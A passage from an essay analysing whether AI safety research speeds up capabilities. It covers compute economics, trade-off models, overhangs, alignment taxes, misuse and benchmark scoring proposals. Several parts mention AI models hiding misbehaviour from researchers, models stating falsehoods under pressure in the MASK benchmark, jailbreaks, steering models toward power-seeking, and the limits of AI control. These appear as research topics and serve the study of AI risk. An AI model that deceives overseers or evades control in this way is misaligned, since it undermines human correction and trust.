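The hospital's effect depends on who would otherwise have used the same computing capacity. Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. If Anthropic keeps its prices fixed and limits each customer's use, other customers will buy whatever capacity the hospital doesn't, so the hospital adds no revenue.

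If prices adjust instead, the answer depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which usage falls when the price rises by 1%. With fixed capacity and constant elasticity, revenue is proportional to A^(1/ε), where A is the level of demand at a given price. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price, so a new customer's whole budget adds to revenue. Gan cites short-run estimates just above 1 for language models and notes that the long-run elasticity may be higher.

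| Situation | Additional share of a small customer's payment |
|---|---|
| No spare capacity, fixed prices | None |
| No spare capacity, flexible prices, elasticity of 1 | All |
| No spare capacity, flexible prices, elasticity of 2 | About half |
| Spare capacity | All, minus the cost of serving the customer |

Anthropic's position is probably between these cases. It has had too little compute, but price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A company turning away customers at every price would have little reason to offer discounts, unless its new models were cheaper to run.

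The hospital might also have bought from OpenAI instead, in which case its payment would give Anthropic additional revenue but would not add to funding for frontier development as a whole. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August, an average increase of about $1 million every five minutes.

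The $400,000 average is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess for one ordinary customer. It could be too low for a customer whose success persuades others to buy. For example, the first hospital to show that a model reduces deaths might bring in a hundred other hospitals.

### Usage data and RAND's feedback loop

People's use of a model can also help developers improve the next one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on requests that people had typed into earlier versions. Developers can learn from such requests what people want and where the model fails, both of which are hard to guess in advance.

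Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, includes this effect in a model of competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. In its simplest version, hardware is plentiful and two equations describe the leader's advantage:

change in x per year = −a·x + β·z

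change in z per year = ρ·x − b·z

Here x is the leader's advantage in AI quality, and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI. The terms with a and b make both advantages fade as the follower copies and catches up. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, through data and experience, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases use. If βρ is greater than ab, the advantages grow instead of fading.

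If the leader starts with equal advantages in quality and use, and the decay rates a and b are both 0.14, each advantage would halve in about five years without feedback. If the feedback rates β and ρ are both 0.10, the decline slows and the advantages take 17 years to halve. If both are 0.20, the advantages double about every 12 years. Sytsma calls this feedback loop a deployment flywheel. When hardware is scarce, wealth creates a second loop, because the richer economy can build more data centres, use AI more widely and learn more from using it.

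β is an assumption in this model, not a measurement. Many of the real parameter values are unknown, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different ones. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably. The model covers whole economies and has a single β for every use of AI, so it can't show how much a developer learns from one hospital. A developer could measure that by running an experiment like NVIDIA's, with and without data from medical users.

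For hospitals, β may be close to zero, because patient records are confidential and contracts with businesses commonly prevent the developer from training on their data. The developer can still learn from complaints and by seeing which features doctors use or abandon.

### Frontier access or a small specialised model

A hospital that wants software to find fractures in X-rays can often use a small specialised model on its own computers. The payment goes to a company that doesn't train frontier models, and the images stay in the hospital. Some indirect effects remain, since the hospital buys chips and a good result improves the reputation of AI in general, but very little of the money funds frontier training.

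Summarising records, answering staff questions and drafting letters are harder to separate from general ability. A small model might miss an allergy that a frontier model would catch, and patients would be harmed. The hospital could spend less by using the frontier model only for difficult cases. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. On those terms, a hospital that sent Anthropic a tenth of its requests might pay it roughly a tenth of what it would for all of them, or somewhat more if the difficult cases are longer.

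A national health service that required all its hospitals to use one frontier model could give the developer a large, dependable income, which would make it easier to borrow money and order chips years ahead. Anthropic has been trying to get business customers to sign contracts that offer lower prices in return for fixed minimum spending over several years.

### What a safety label can bring in

Ren and colleagues describe three sources of safetywashing: association with safety researchers, public relations and grant applications. Each can bring in resources that a developer could also use for capabilities.

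A project with well-known safety researchers can attract staff who would refuse to work on making AI more capable. In the formula Tadepalli uses, 1% more research labour speeds up progress by 0.55%, while 1% more compute speeds it up by 0.45%. A project that attracts a few excellent researchers could therefore advance capabilities more than one that brings in a few million dollars.

When a safety benchmark tracks capability, a company can use a higher score on it to reassure customers or regulators. Ren and colleagues also discuss the complaint that alignment has become "business alignment", in which developers train models to satisfy customers at tasks such as completing code and editing text. Whether or not the complaint is fair, it helps explain why a company might sincerely regard the same work as both safety research and product development.

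Grant applications bring in money directly. A researcher who wants to make models better at long tasks can tell a safety funder that reliable models are safer and a company that they are more useful. Both claims may be true, but the funder would still need to ask whether the company would have paid for the work anyway.

Anthropic also uses safety branding in its share offering. The cover of its amended filing connects the company's unusual legal structure with a commitment to AI safety. That structure gives the label substance. The company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for the opposite of safetywashing. He thinks the company played down the dangers of AI, and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal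 business.

### Medical promise as an argument for speed

At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, talked about cancer vaccines designed with AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that diseases would be cured at an unprecedented rate. The data centres could support medical research, but they could equally train and run general models.

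The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has stakes in AI companies, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it a form of murder when people die because others stopped the development of AI that could have saved them.

Developers have serious reasons for a milder version of this argument. If better AI would bring a cure forward by a year, delaying that AI would lead to deaths the cure could have prevented. General models have also overtaken specialised ones in some scientific fields, so narrow systems can't always provide the same benefits. And a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may want revenue to stay at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and influence the rules. Part of that revenue pays for safety research, though perhaps not a large part. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on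 rough labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers divide their compute, which would make such claims easier to check.

The argument is weaker when something other than intelligence is holding medicine back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he discussed limits such as slow experiments, scarce data and clinical trials. If a hospital can't get its existing software approved, or has no staff to install it, it won't save more patients when a developer finishes its next model sooner.

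People can be optimistic about medicine without being committed to building AI as fast as possible. In 2026, Amodei called on developers to coordinate in slowing frontier development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's position is that most of this slowdown has to cover the whole industry, because one company slowing down by itself would do no good.

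## Weighing a capability gain against a safety gain

A project with a capability externality can still be worth doing. A simple test is whether its safety gain lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than the earlier arrival of dangerous AI raises it:

fall in probability of catastrophe > days lost × cost of each lost day

Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The days lost are how many days sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the project. With each lost day, people lose the reduction in risk they would have achieved by using that day to prepare.

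Suppose a project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by three days, and each day sooner raises the probability by 0.01 points. The three days add 0.03 points, so the project lowers the probability by 0.07 points overall. If it brought dangerous AI forward by ten days, the two effects would cancel out.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. Someone who counts each lost day as a loss of 0.05 points would put the total loss at 0.15 and reject the project. The test is therefore most useful for finding which number people disagree about.

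### What a lost day costs

An extra day of preparation reduces the risk from AI, but it also leaves people exposed for another day to dangers that safe and very capable AI might remove. The net harm of losing that day is the reduction in AI risk it would have brought, minus the harm from the extra exposure.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he estimates the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, a year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for the first few years.

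If a year of delay lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point, and the 0.1% were the only offset, losing a day would do a net harm of about 0.0025 points, a quarter of the figure in the example. If the year of delay lowered the risk by less than 0.1 points, bringing AI forward would be a net benefit.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the things to accelerate in 2002, and in 2026 he analysed whether delaying it would benefit people now alive. According to Carlsmith, he found that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk from AI were 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% figure for their yearly risk of death is too high, and considers ignoring future people a glaring moral omission.

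A lost day may also matter much more at some times than at others. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares rejects the argument that research is good on net if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He imagines that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

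If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. On these assumptions, bringing it forward by up to a year does no harm, but bringing it forward by any more makes success impossible. A project that brings it forward by two years therefore rules out success, even if it completes all 900 years of the parallel work.

Soares admits that reality is more complicated, but he expects time to be a key resource. He thinks many people can easily share the work of observing how current models behave, while developing the right concepts for understanding minds may take a generation of researchers. One commenter objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid wartime progress shows. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Building advanced AI may also involve slow steps that extra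 people can't speed up. If so, a safety researcher who helps only with the capability work that can be divided up may not bring dangerous AI forward much.

### If others would have made the gain anyway

The three lost days in the example could come from a method that speeds up AI progress by 2% and is published 150 days before anyone else would have found it, since 2% of 150 is three. The number of days lost depends heavily on this head start.

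| When someone else would have found the method | Days lost | Cost in points | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days later | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 150 days later | 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 days later | 20 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The safety gain needs the same adjustment. If someone else would have made the same safety discovery a month later, most of the 0.1 points would have come anyway. With only 0.005 points left, the project in the first row would fail the test. The counterfactual argument is therefore strongest for projects that combine a capability gain others are about to make with a safety gain they would neglect. Such projects may be common, because companies have more reason to look for capability gains than for safety gains.

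*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the claim that pushing capabilities hardly matters if others will soon do similar work. It argues that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that there aren't many machine learning researchers at the cutting edge. A useful idea can therefore go unused for longer than outsiders expect. This is a good reason to estimate how long each idea would otherwise have gone unused, but it doesn't show that this is usually a long time.

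Another defence is that safety researchers contribute only a tiny share of capability progress. Christiano made this point about RLHF and estimated his own effect at perhaps a few days. But the test compares the externality with the project's own safety gain, which is probably tiny too. Three days is less than a thousandth of a decade, but that is still too much if the project lowers the risk by only 0.02 points.

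### Capability research is already crowded

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, or roughly how much risk a solution would remove, how few people are working on the problem, and how much progress extra work would bring. They think a problem is more likely to be neglected if it concerns rare disasters or the far future, or if most researchers lack the skills for it. Capability research is, in their words, "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers needn't add to it.

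This is a good argument against counting a capability gain as one of a project's main benefits. It is a weaker argument for avoiding externalities, because if one more researcher adds little to a crowded field, an accidental contribution to it also does little harm. A safety researcher who accepts the argument should choose the project with the largest safety gain and worry about the externality only if it is unusually large.

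### Carlsmith's model

The test adds up gains and losses without showing how one affects the other. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers a simple model of the relationship. An actor's capability frontier is the level of AI that the actor, such as a company, has developed or deployed so far. Its safety range is the highest level it could develop or deploy safely. The actor is safe as long as its safety range stays above its capability frontier.

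Safety research extends the safety range, which is the range of capabilities an actor can develop safely. Risk evaluation lets the actor determine where that range ends, where the capability frontier is, and when the frontier might move past the range. Capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop before that happens.

Suppose the frontier is at 50 on some scale and rises one point a month, while the safety range is at 60 and rises half a point a month. They will cross in 20 months. A project that immediately raises the range by three points and the frontier by two delays the crossing to 22 months. Another project immediately raises the range by two points but makes the frontier rise 10% faster from then on. The gap starts at 12 points and shrinks by 0.6 a month, so they cross in 20 months, the same as without the project. A lasting increase in the frontier's speed can therefore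 cancel a safety gain that looks larger at first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the model to argue that faster progress is dangerous even if safety research also benefits from better AI. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation of systems is in use for half as long, so researchers have half as long to do safety research with it. They will then have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

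They also point out that much safety research consists of risk evaluation, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. Evaluation has little value if nobody can stop development when a test gives an alarming result. AI control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from doing harm, works only up to a certain level of capability. The safety gain therefore depends partly on whether companies exercise restraint. A better test for deception might be worth 0.1 points if companies would act on the results, but close to zero in an all-out race.

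### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some researchers defend capability work by arguing that they can't solve the alignment problem without stronger models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view: findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models can do alignment research themselves. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, likewise says that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology.

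The claim is clearly true up to a point. A commenter on Soares's post noted that the visual patterns learned by a small network trained on handwritten digits don't mean much to a person, while those in deeper networks trained on photographs mostly do. Someone who refused to study larger networks would have learned less about interpretability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of important, neglected and tractable safety problems to work on with existing models. When a problem needs stronger models, safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. This reply holds for most academics and independent researchers, who can study frontier models through paid access, or download open models such as Kimi K3 that aren't far behind. It is less convincing for research that requires a frontier model's parameters or training process, which usually only the developer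 can examine.

Not all the necessary preparations get easier as models improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the examples of keeping dangerous systems away from malicious people and reaching an agreement between the United States and China. AI might help with such tasks, but legislation and public debate take time. Even if losing a day to faster AI progress doesn't set back alignment researchers, because they gain a better model to study, it can still set back everyone else.

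A company may also argue that it should get ahead of its competitors because it has the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it highly doubtful that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They argue that even if a company could, it might reduce risk more by spending the same resources on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competitors can catch up by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs.

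### Overhangs

Some people argue that holding back a capability gain only creates an overhang, a stock of unused ideas or computing power that developers could quickly turn into more capable AI. On this view, someone will eventually use the idea, progress will jump, and society will have less time to adapt than if the same progress had been gradual.

This argument works only if the gain would almost certainly have happened anyway and making it early doesn't lead to further gains. The second condition often fails, because an impressive new product attracts investment, and researchers who get a better model sooner have longer to find the next improvement. The project then makes all later progress come sooner, not just the original gain.

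Another commenter on Soares's post proposed something similar, with numbers. In this commenter's view, the important quantity is the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Keeping actual systems close to the limit of what is possible might lengthen this period, and each doubling would be worth perhaps 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. An extra day would add about 0.0004 to 0.0008 percentage points if the period lasts five years, and five times as much if it lasts one year.

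One person replied by asking why capability work by safety researchers wouldn't bring superintelligence forward as much as it brings forward the start of the period. Another expected people to build superintelligence before they understood how it worked, which would leave no such period to lengthen. A day near the end of development can be worth more than a day now, but anyone who makes the overhang argument on that basis still has to show that speeding up now will slow development later.

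Overhangs are a more serious problem for a long pause than for a researcher's decision not to publish one method, which creates a far smaller overhang. Carlsmith lists them among the ways a pause could do harm, and his figures for algorithmic progress give an idea of their size. He starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the later estimate of a sixfold fall each year, these times would be about 1.3 and 2.6 years. Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, since fewer people would be working on it.

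### Alignment methods that pay for themselves

An alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, is negative if the alignment method also makes the system more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from the company AE Studio, argues that such methods can be better than ones that leave capability unchanged, because companies are determined to build more capable AI and will adopt a method that helps them do it even if they don't care about safety. The ideal method would remove the existential risk from AI and be so useful that no company could compete without it.

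*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes the related argument that companies can choose only among methods they know about, so a researcher who discovers a safe and profitable one can change what companies do.

A safety method that also advances capabilities can be the better choice if companies use it more widely, as two invented methods illustrate. The first would lower the risk by 0.5 points if everyone used it, without affecting capability, but companies use it for only 10% of frontier development, so it lowers the risk by about 0.05 points. The second would lower the risk by only 0.2 points if everyone used it, but companies use it for 90% of development, so it lowers the risk by 0.18 points. It also brings dangerous AI forward by five days. If each of those days adds 0.01 points of risk, the second method's net reduction is 0.13 points, which is more than the first method's.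 If each day adds 0.03 points, the net reduction is only 0.03 points, and the first method is better.

The main example in AE Studio's post is RLHF, which every major developer adopted and which made models less toxic and more useful. The post also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of reasoning improves both safety and performance, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way. AE Studio is most excited about building concern for others into an AI system's goals, but this is still speculative.

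One objection from critics was that comparing GPT-4 with its base model doesn't measure an alignment tax, because the extra training taught the model both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. Learning to answer questions makes the model more useful, while learning to refuse probably makes it slightly less useful. A fairer experiment would train one copy to be helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless. If the purely helpful copy were more capable, harmlessness would still carry a tax, even though the combined training had improved on the base model.

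Another critic noted that even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average, a safe system may remain harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio accepted this. A third argued that the alignment tax is still positive if a company could gain more capability by spending the same money on something else. A fourth argued that RLHF makes the situation worse because it hides failures that people would otherwise notice and try to fix. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar worry, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. In 2022 they thought that many companies plainly lacked credible safety efforts, but that people should watch for the problem in future.

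The post also reports a survey in which more than 100 alignment researchers generally disagreed with statements hostile to capability work. One statement was that nobody should do alignment research that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Almost any research has some probability of that, so even a very cautious researcher could disagree with the statement.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes the adoption argument again, comparing alignment to the lightweight design of the F-16 fighter, an idea that military leaders first dismissed as naïve. The company does alignment research itself, so it has an interest in the claim. The argument is still sound, as RLHF shows, but wide adoption does little for safety if the method only makes models look safer.

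### Methods that make misuse easier

An alignment method can also do harm without making a model more capable. A model that reliably does what its operators want will also do what operators with terrible aims want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way.

RLHF trains models to be helpful and honest, which makes them better sources of dangerous information for anyone who gets past their refusals. Training a model to be harmless counteracts this, but people keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its activations. A developer can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, or to do the opposite.

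The danger of a technique depends on who can use it. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to jailbreak it, but RLHF requires permission to train the model further, and representation engineering requires access to its activations. Normally only the developer of a closed model has that access, but publishing a model's parameters gives it to everyone.

A before-and-after test of general capability would miss this harm. A model could get the same scores in mathematics, programming and science after alignment training and still be more dangerous because it follows instructions better. The misuse risk therefore needs to be counted separately. If the project in the original example lowered the risk of losing control of AI by 0.1 points but raised the risk of catastrophic misuse by 0.04, its safety gain would be 0.06 points. After subtracting 0.03 for the three lost days, the project would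 still pass, but only by 0.03 points.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think every alignment method must involve this trade-off. They favour making models harder to jailbreak, AI control and, above all, good governance. The size of the trade-off is uncertain. They cite two early studies that found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with a language model and those made with only the internet, but note that later models seem more useful for such tasks.

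### When AI does the research

An AI system that can write code, design experiments, run them and analyse the results can work on either safety or capabilities. Building a better one is therefore a capability gain that might also be the largest safety gain available. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research especially important because human researchers are scarce and slow, though he stresses that AIs doing this research will need time as well.

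Such a system's effect on safety depends on how people use it. Anthropic roughly estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week. If AI made all research 10% more productive and the shares stayed the same, other research would gain about 16 times as much extra work as safety research. Safety research would grow at the same rate as the rest, but governments and the public would have less time to respond to each new generation of models.

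Safety research might not keep pace even in relative terms. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An AI researcher can try a thousand changes to a training program and keep those that make it faster. It is much harder to tell which changes make a model more honest, especially if the model may be hiding its misbehaviour.

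Suppose AI makes capability research five times as fast and safety research three times as fast. Each step in capability then comes with 40% less safety work than before. To restore the old proportion, a company that spent 6% of its research effort on safety would have to spend nearly 10%, assuming that twice the effort produces twice the progress. That assumption is probably too generous, because doubling everything that goes into research needn't double the rate of progress, since a second team may only repeat the work of the first (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). This limits capability research too, but if Soares is right that alignment depends more on slow conceptual work, adding AI researchers will speed up alignment less than capability research.

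In some areas, faster research could instead favour defence. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI getting good at predicting how and when someone might attempt a biological attack before it gets good at helping with one. Automation also gives human researchers more time to supervise AI, though they may spend it on capabilities instead.

There is little evidence so far about which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies find out by testing AI systems on both kinds of research and surveying their staff. A more reliable but more expensive method is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare how much AI speeds up safety and capability work.

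## Proposals to score projects by how much they advance capability

A funder who wants to weigh a project's capability gain against its safety gain needs an estimate of both, preferably before paying for the work. Proposals for estimating the capability gain range from a questionnaire about a single paper to a formula with a cut-off.

### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet for researchers to fill in about their own work and include in an appendix. Eight of its 15 questions concern how the work might reduce existential risks (x-risks), six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last leaves room for anything else.

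Two of the six require a written answer. Researchers explain how the work improves safety more than general capability, then argue against themselves by describing a way it could hasten general capabilities or a catastrophe. The other four are boxes to tick:

- **General tasks:** the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- **General goals:** it helps with any of a long list of aims, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness.
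- **Correlation with general aptitude:** in people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill.
- **Safety via capabilities:** the safety gain accompanies or results from progress in other capabilities or the study of AI.

The aptitude question uses people as a guide because they are the general intelligences that already exist. Answering it requires no experiment, but a skill that correlates with intelligence in people may not do so in language models.

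Hendrycks and Mazeika treat each tick as some evidence of a capability externality. They give no rule for adding up the ticks, and they warn that no single answer is decisive. The completed sheet is therefore a disclosure that readers still have to judge.

The questions on long-term impact also include a box for methods that trade off against capability or economic usefulness. A tick means that companies might not adopt the method unless regulation requires it. A method can therefore be marked down for lowering capability as well as for raising it.

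The worked examples show that filling in the boxes takes a lot of judgment. One covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Its developers modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, so that their experiments would run in a reasonable time. The sheet describes this as a contribution to capabilities research, but the box for general goals, which include efficiency, is left unticked. The stated reasons are that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already offered similar speedups. This counterfactual argument is sensible, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had both worked on Jiminy Cricket, and someone who hadn't might have ticked the box.

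### Four completed sheets

*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on RLHF with human teachers who have different levels of expertise, contains the most candid of four sheets by users of the form. The researchers admit that better reward models could make state-of-the-art systems more capable, hasten existential risk, and let people with less expertise train advanced AI. They say their work does not directly advance any applied task, because it mainly describes a problem and its experiments use small simulated control tasks. On balance they expect progress in reward modelling to reduce existential risk, but say they are uncertain.

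Their main argument is that RLHF helps with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as alignment research, and so keeps those tasks from falling behind ones with easily specified goals, such as maximising clicks. A sceptic would ask why alignment research should benefit more than management, sales or weapons design, whose goals can also be hard to specify.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes how to catch a model's mistakes when nobody knows the right answer, by checking whether the model contradicts itself. For instance, the probabilities it gives for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. On the sheet, the researchers answer the question about safety-capabilities balance by saying that they "intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper". They admit that later attempts to pass the checks might improve capabilities, but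 say this is true of all research on evaluation. They leave all four boxes empty.

A sceptic would argue from the paper's own results that a developer could get a better consistency score from a stronger model. GPT-3.5 broke the rule about opposite questions by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 10.9%. The researchers also measured how much a chess program's evaluation of a position changed after its recommended move. Large changes fell from 11.2% of positions to 0.03% when the program searched 3,200 nodes instead of one, which also makes it play better.

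But the score can also change while the model stays the same. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to think about the opposite question first, violations of that rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of Bayes' rule, another consistency check, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The empty boxes are a defensible description of the paper's own contribution, since publishing a test doesn't make any model stronger, but they are less informative about what developers will do with the test.

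*Representation Engineering* (2023) presents methods for reading and steering a model's activations. According to its sheet, the work brings no broad gain in general capability because the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. That is a reason to expect a small externality, but a fixed model can still become part of a more capable system. When Lightman and colleagues added a step grader to GPT-4, they got more correct answers in mathematics without changing GPT-4. Scores on ordinary benchmarks with and without the nudging would help test the sheet's claim.

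The remaining sheet is in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper about aligning AI with the values of individuals, organisations, countries and the world. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the framework to give different AI systems conflicting goals. Otherwise, they think it speeds up general capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. Yet they tick "safety via capabilities", which the consistency researchers left empty despite their results with GPT-4 and chess. They may have ticked it because its wording includes "or the study of AI", which is broad enough to cover almost any paper in the field.

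Comparing these sheets by counting ticks would therefore be a mistake. The counts partly reflect how literally people read the questions, and the most candid researchers can look the most dangerous. The answers quoted here are also arguments rather than measurements, although Hendrycks and Mazeika separately advise researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability.

### Reporting a correlation with every benchmark

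Ren and colleagues propose a quantitative measure instead, which they apply to benchmarks rather than papers. They recommend that people who publish a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation and try to design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. They also say developers shouldn't claim that a model is safer unless they have made differential progress, and shouldn't advertise it with benchmarks that mostly track capability.

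Ren and colleagues describe a correlation with capability below 40% as low, but they don't say how high it must be to make a benchmark unacceptable. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would turn out to be independent of capability, so a funder can't know a proposed benchmark's correlation until someone has built it and tested dozens of models on it.

Some later papers follow the advice, at least in part. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model will state something it believes to be false when pressured. Across 27 models, training compute correlated 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute had more correct beliefs but were not more willing to state them. This is the kind of design Ren and colleagues had in mind, though it uses compute in place of a capability score. The paper is weak evidence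 that the advice has spread, since Ren led this project too.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 data to choose nine benchmarks it calls "safetywashing-proof", covering ethical behaviour, jailbreaks, bias and calibration. Most correlate little with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. This is a good use of the data, but "proof" is too strong, since Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability in newer models.

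The ten recommendations from Yu and colleagues focus instead on looking for unknown risks, estimating how likely and severe harms are, and connecting scores to real-world outcomes. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in their sample explicitly describe their blind spots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 benchmarks for agents as safety-only. Several of the 40 include preliminary evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. This evidence is useful, but readers can't compare it across benchmarks without a common capability score.

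Some papers report how a safety benchmark correlates with capability, but this doesn't seem to be standard. Wang and colleagues had to run MMLU and GPQA on their models to find out how four existing benchmarks related to capability. They recommend reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. This is a better rule than reporting only the correlation.

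### Differential progress in cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It looks for projects that make differential progress on cooperative capabilities, meaning that a project should improve the skills AI systems need to reach outcomes good for everyone more than it improves skills they could use to do harm. Clifton and Martin discuss the idea in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a note for the foundation.

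Assessors use their own judgment to decide whether a research proposal gets a grant. This is difficult because many skills can be used both to help people and to harm them. A negotiator who understands what the other side wants can find a deal that suits both, but a con artist needs the same understanding. The ability to make credible commitments helps people keep promises and also helps them make threats.

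A capabilities correlation wouldn't settle such cases. A test of bargaining might track general capability closely and still reward only fair deals, or be unrelated to capability and reward bluffing. A more useful test would be to train an agent and then try it both in games where everyone can gain and in games where one player's gain is another's loss. If it improved only where everyone can gain, the progress would look differential. Even then, the games might be too simple to show how the agent would use its new skills elsewhere.

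### Kapelko's threshold

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) bases a funding rule on the capabilities correlation. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they impose on others. Kapelko proposes a voluntary organisation that would help AI companies share computing power, data and designs. For each deal, it would charge a fee equal to the expected damage from speeding up the race, and it would spend the fees on alignment research.

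Some of that research will also advance capabilities. Kapelko represents this with ρ, the correlation between the funded work and the capability score of Ren and colleagues, and assumes that

growth of the safety learning rate = α(1 − ρ)F

capability drift = μ₀ + κρF

F is annual spending. The safety learning rate determines how quickly research raises the chance that a company can deploy its AI safely. Capability drift is the average growth rate of the value of the companies' AI projects, and this growth brings deployment closer. μ₀ is the drift without the spending. α converts money into safety, and κ converts it into drift.

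Setting F, α and κ to 1 shows the effect of ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the money adds 0.8 to the growth of safety learning and 0.2 to capability drift. At ρ = 0.8, the same money adds 0.2 to safety and 0.8 to drift, which is a quarter as much safety and four times as much drift.

Kapelko then derives a critical value, ρ_crit. If ρ is below it, enough money will let safety research reach the required level before the leading company reaches the point at which it would race to deploy. Above it, no amount of money is enough, because the extra drift outweighs the extra safety. Rearranging Kapelko's formula gives the budget needed, compared with that of a portfolio that leaks nothing:

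relative budget = 1 / (1 − ρ/ρ_crit)

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety learning per unit of money | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capability drift per unit of money | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relative budget if ρ_crit is 0.5 | 1.7 | No budget is enough |
| Relative budget if ρ_crit is 0.9 | 1.3 | 9 |

The value of ρ_crit is higher when dangerous deployment is far off and lower when a lot of safety work remains. It also depends on α/κ, the efficiency of safety spending relative to leakage. These quantities are hard to estimate, so the two values in the table are only illustrations.

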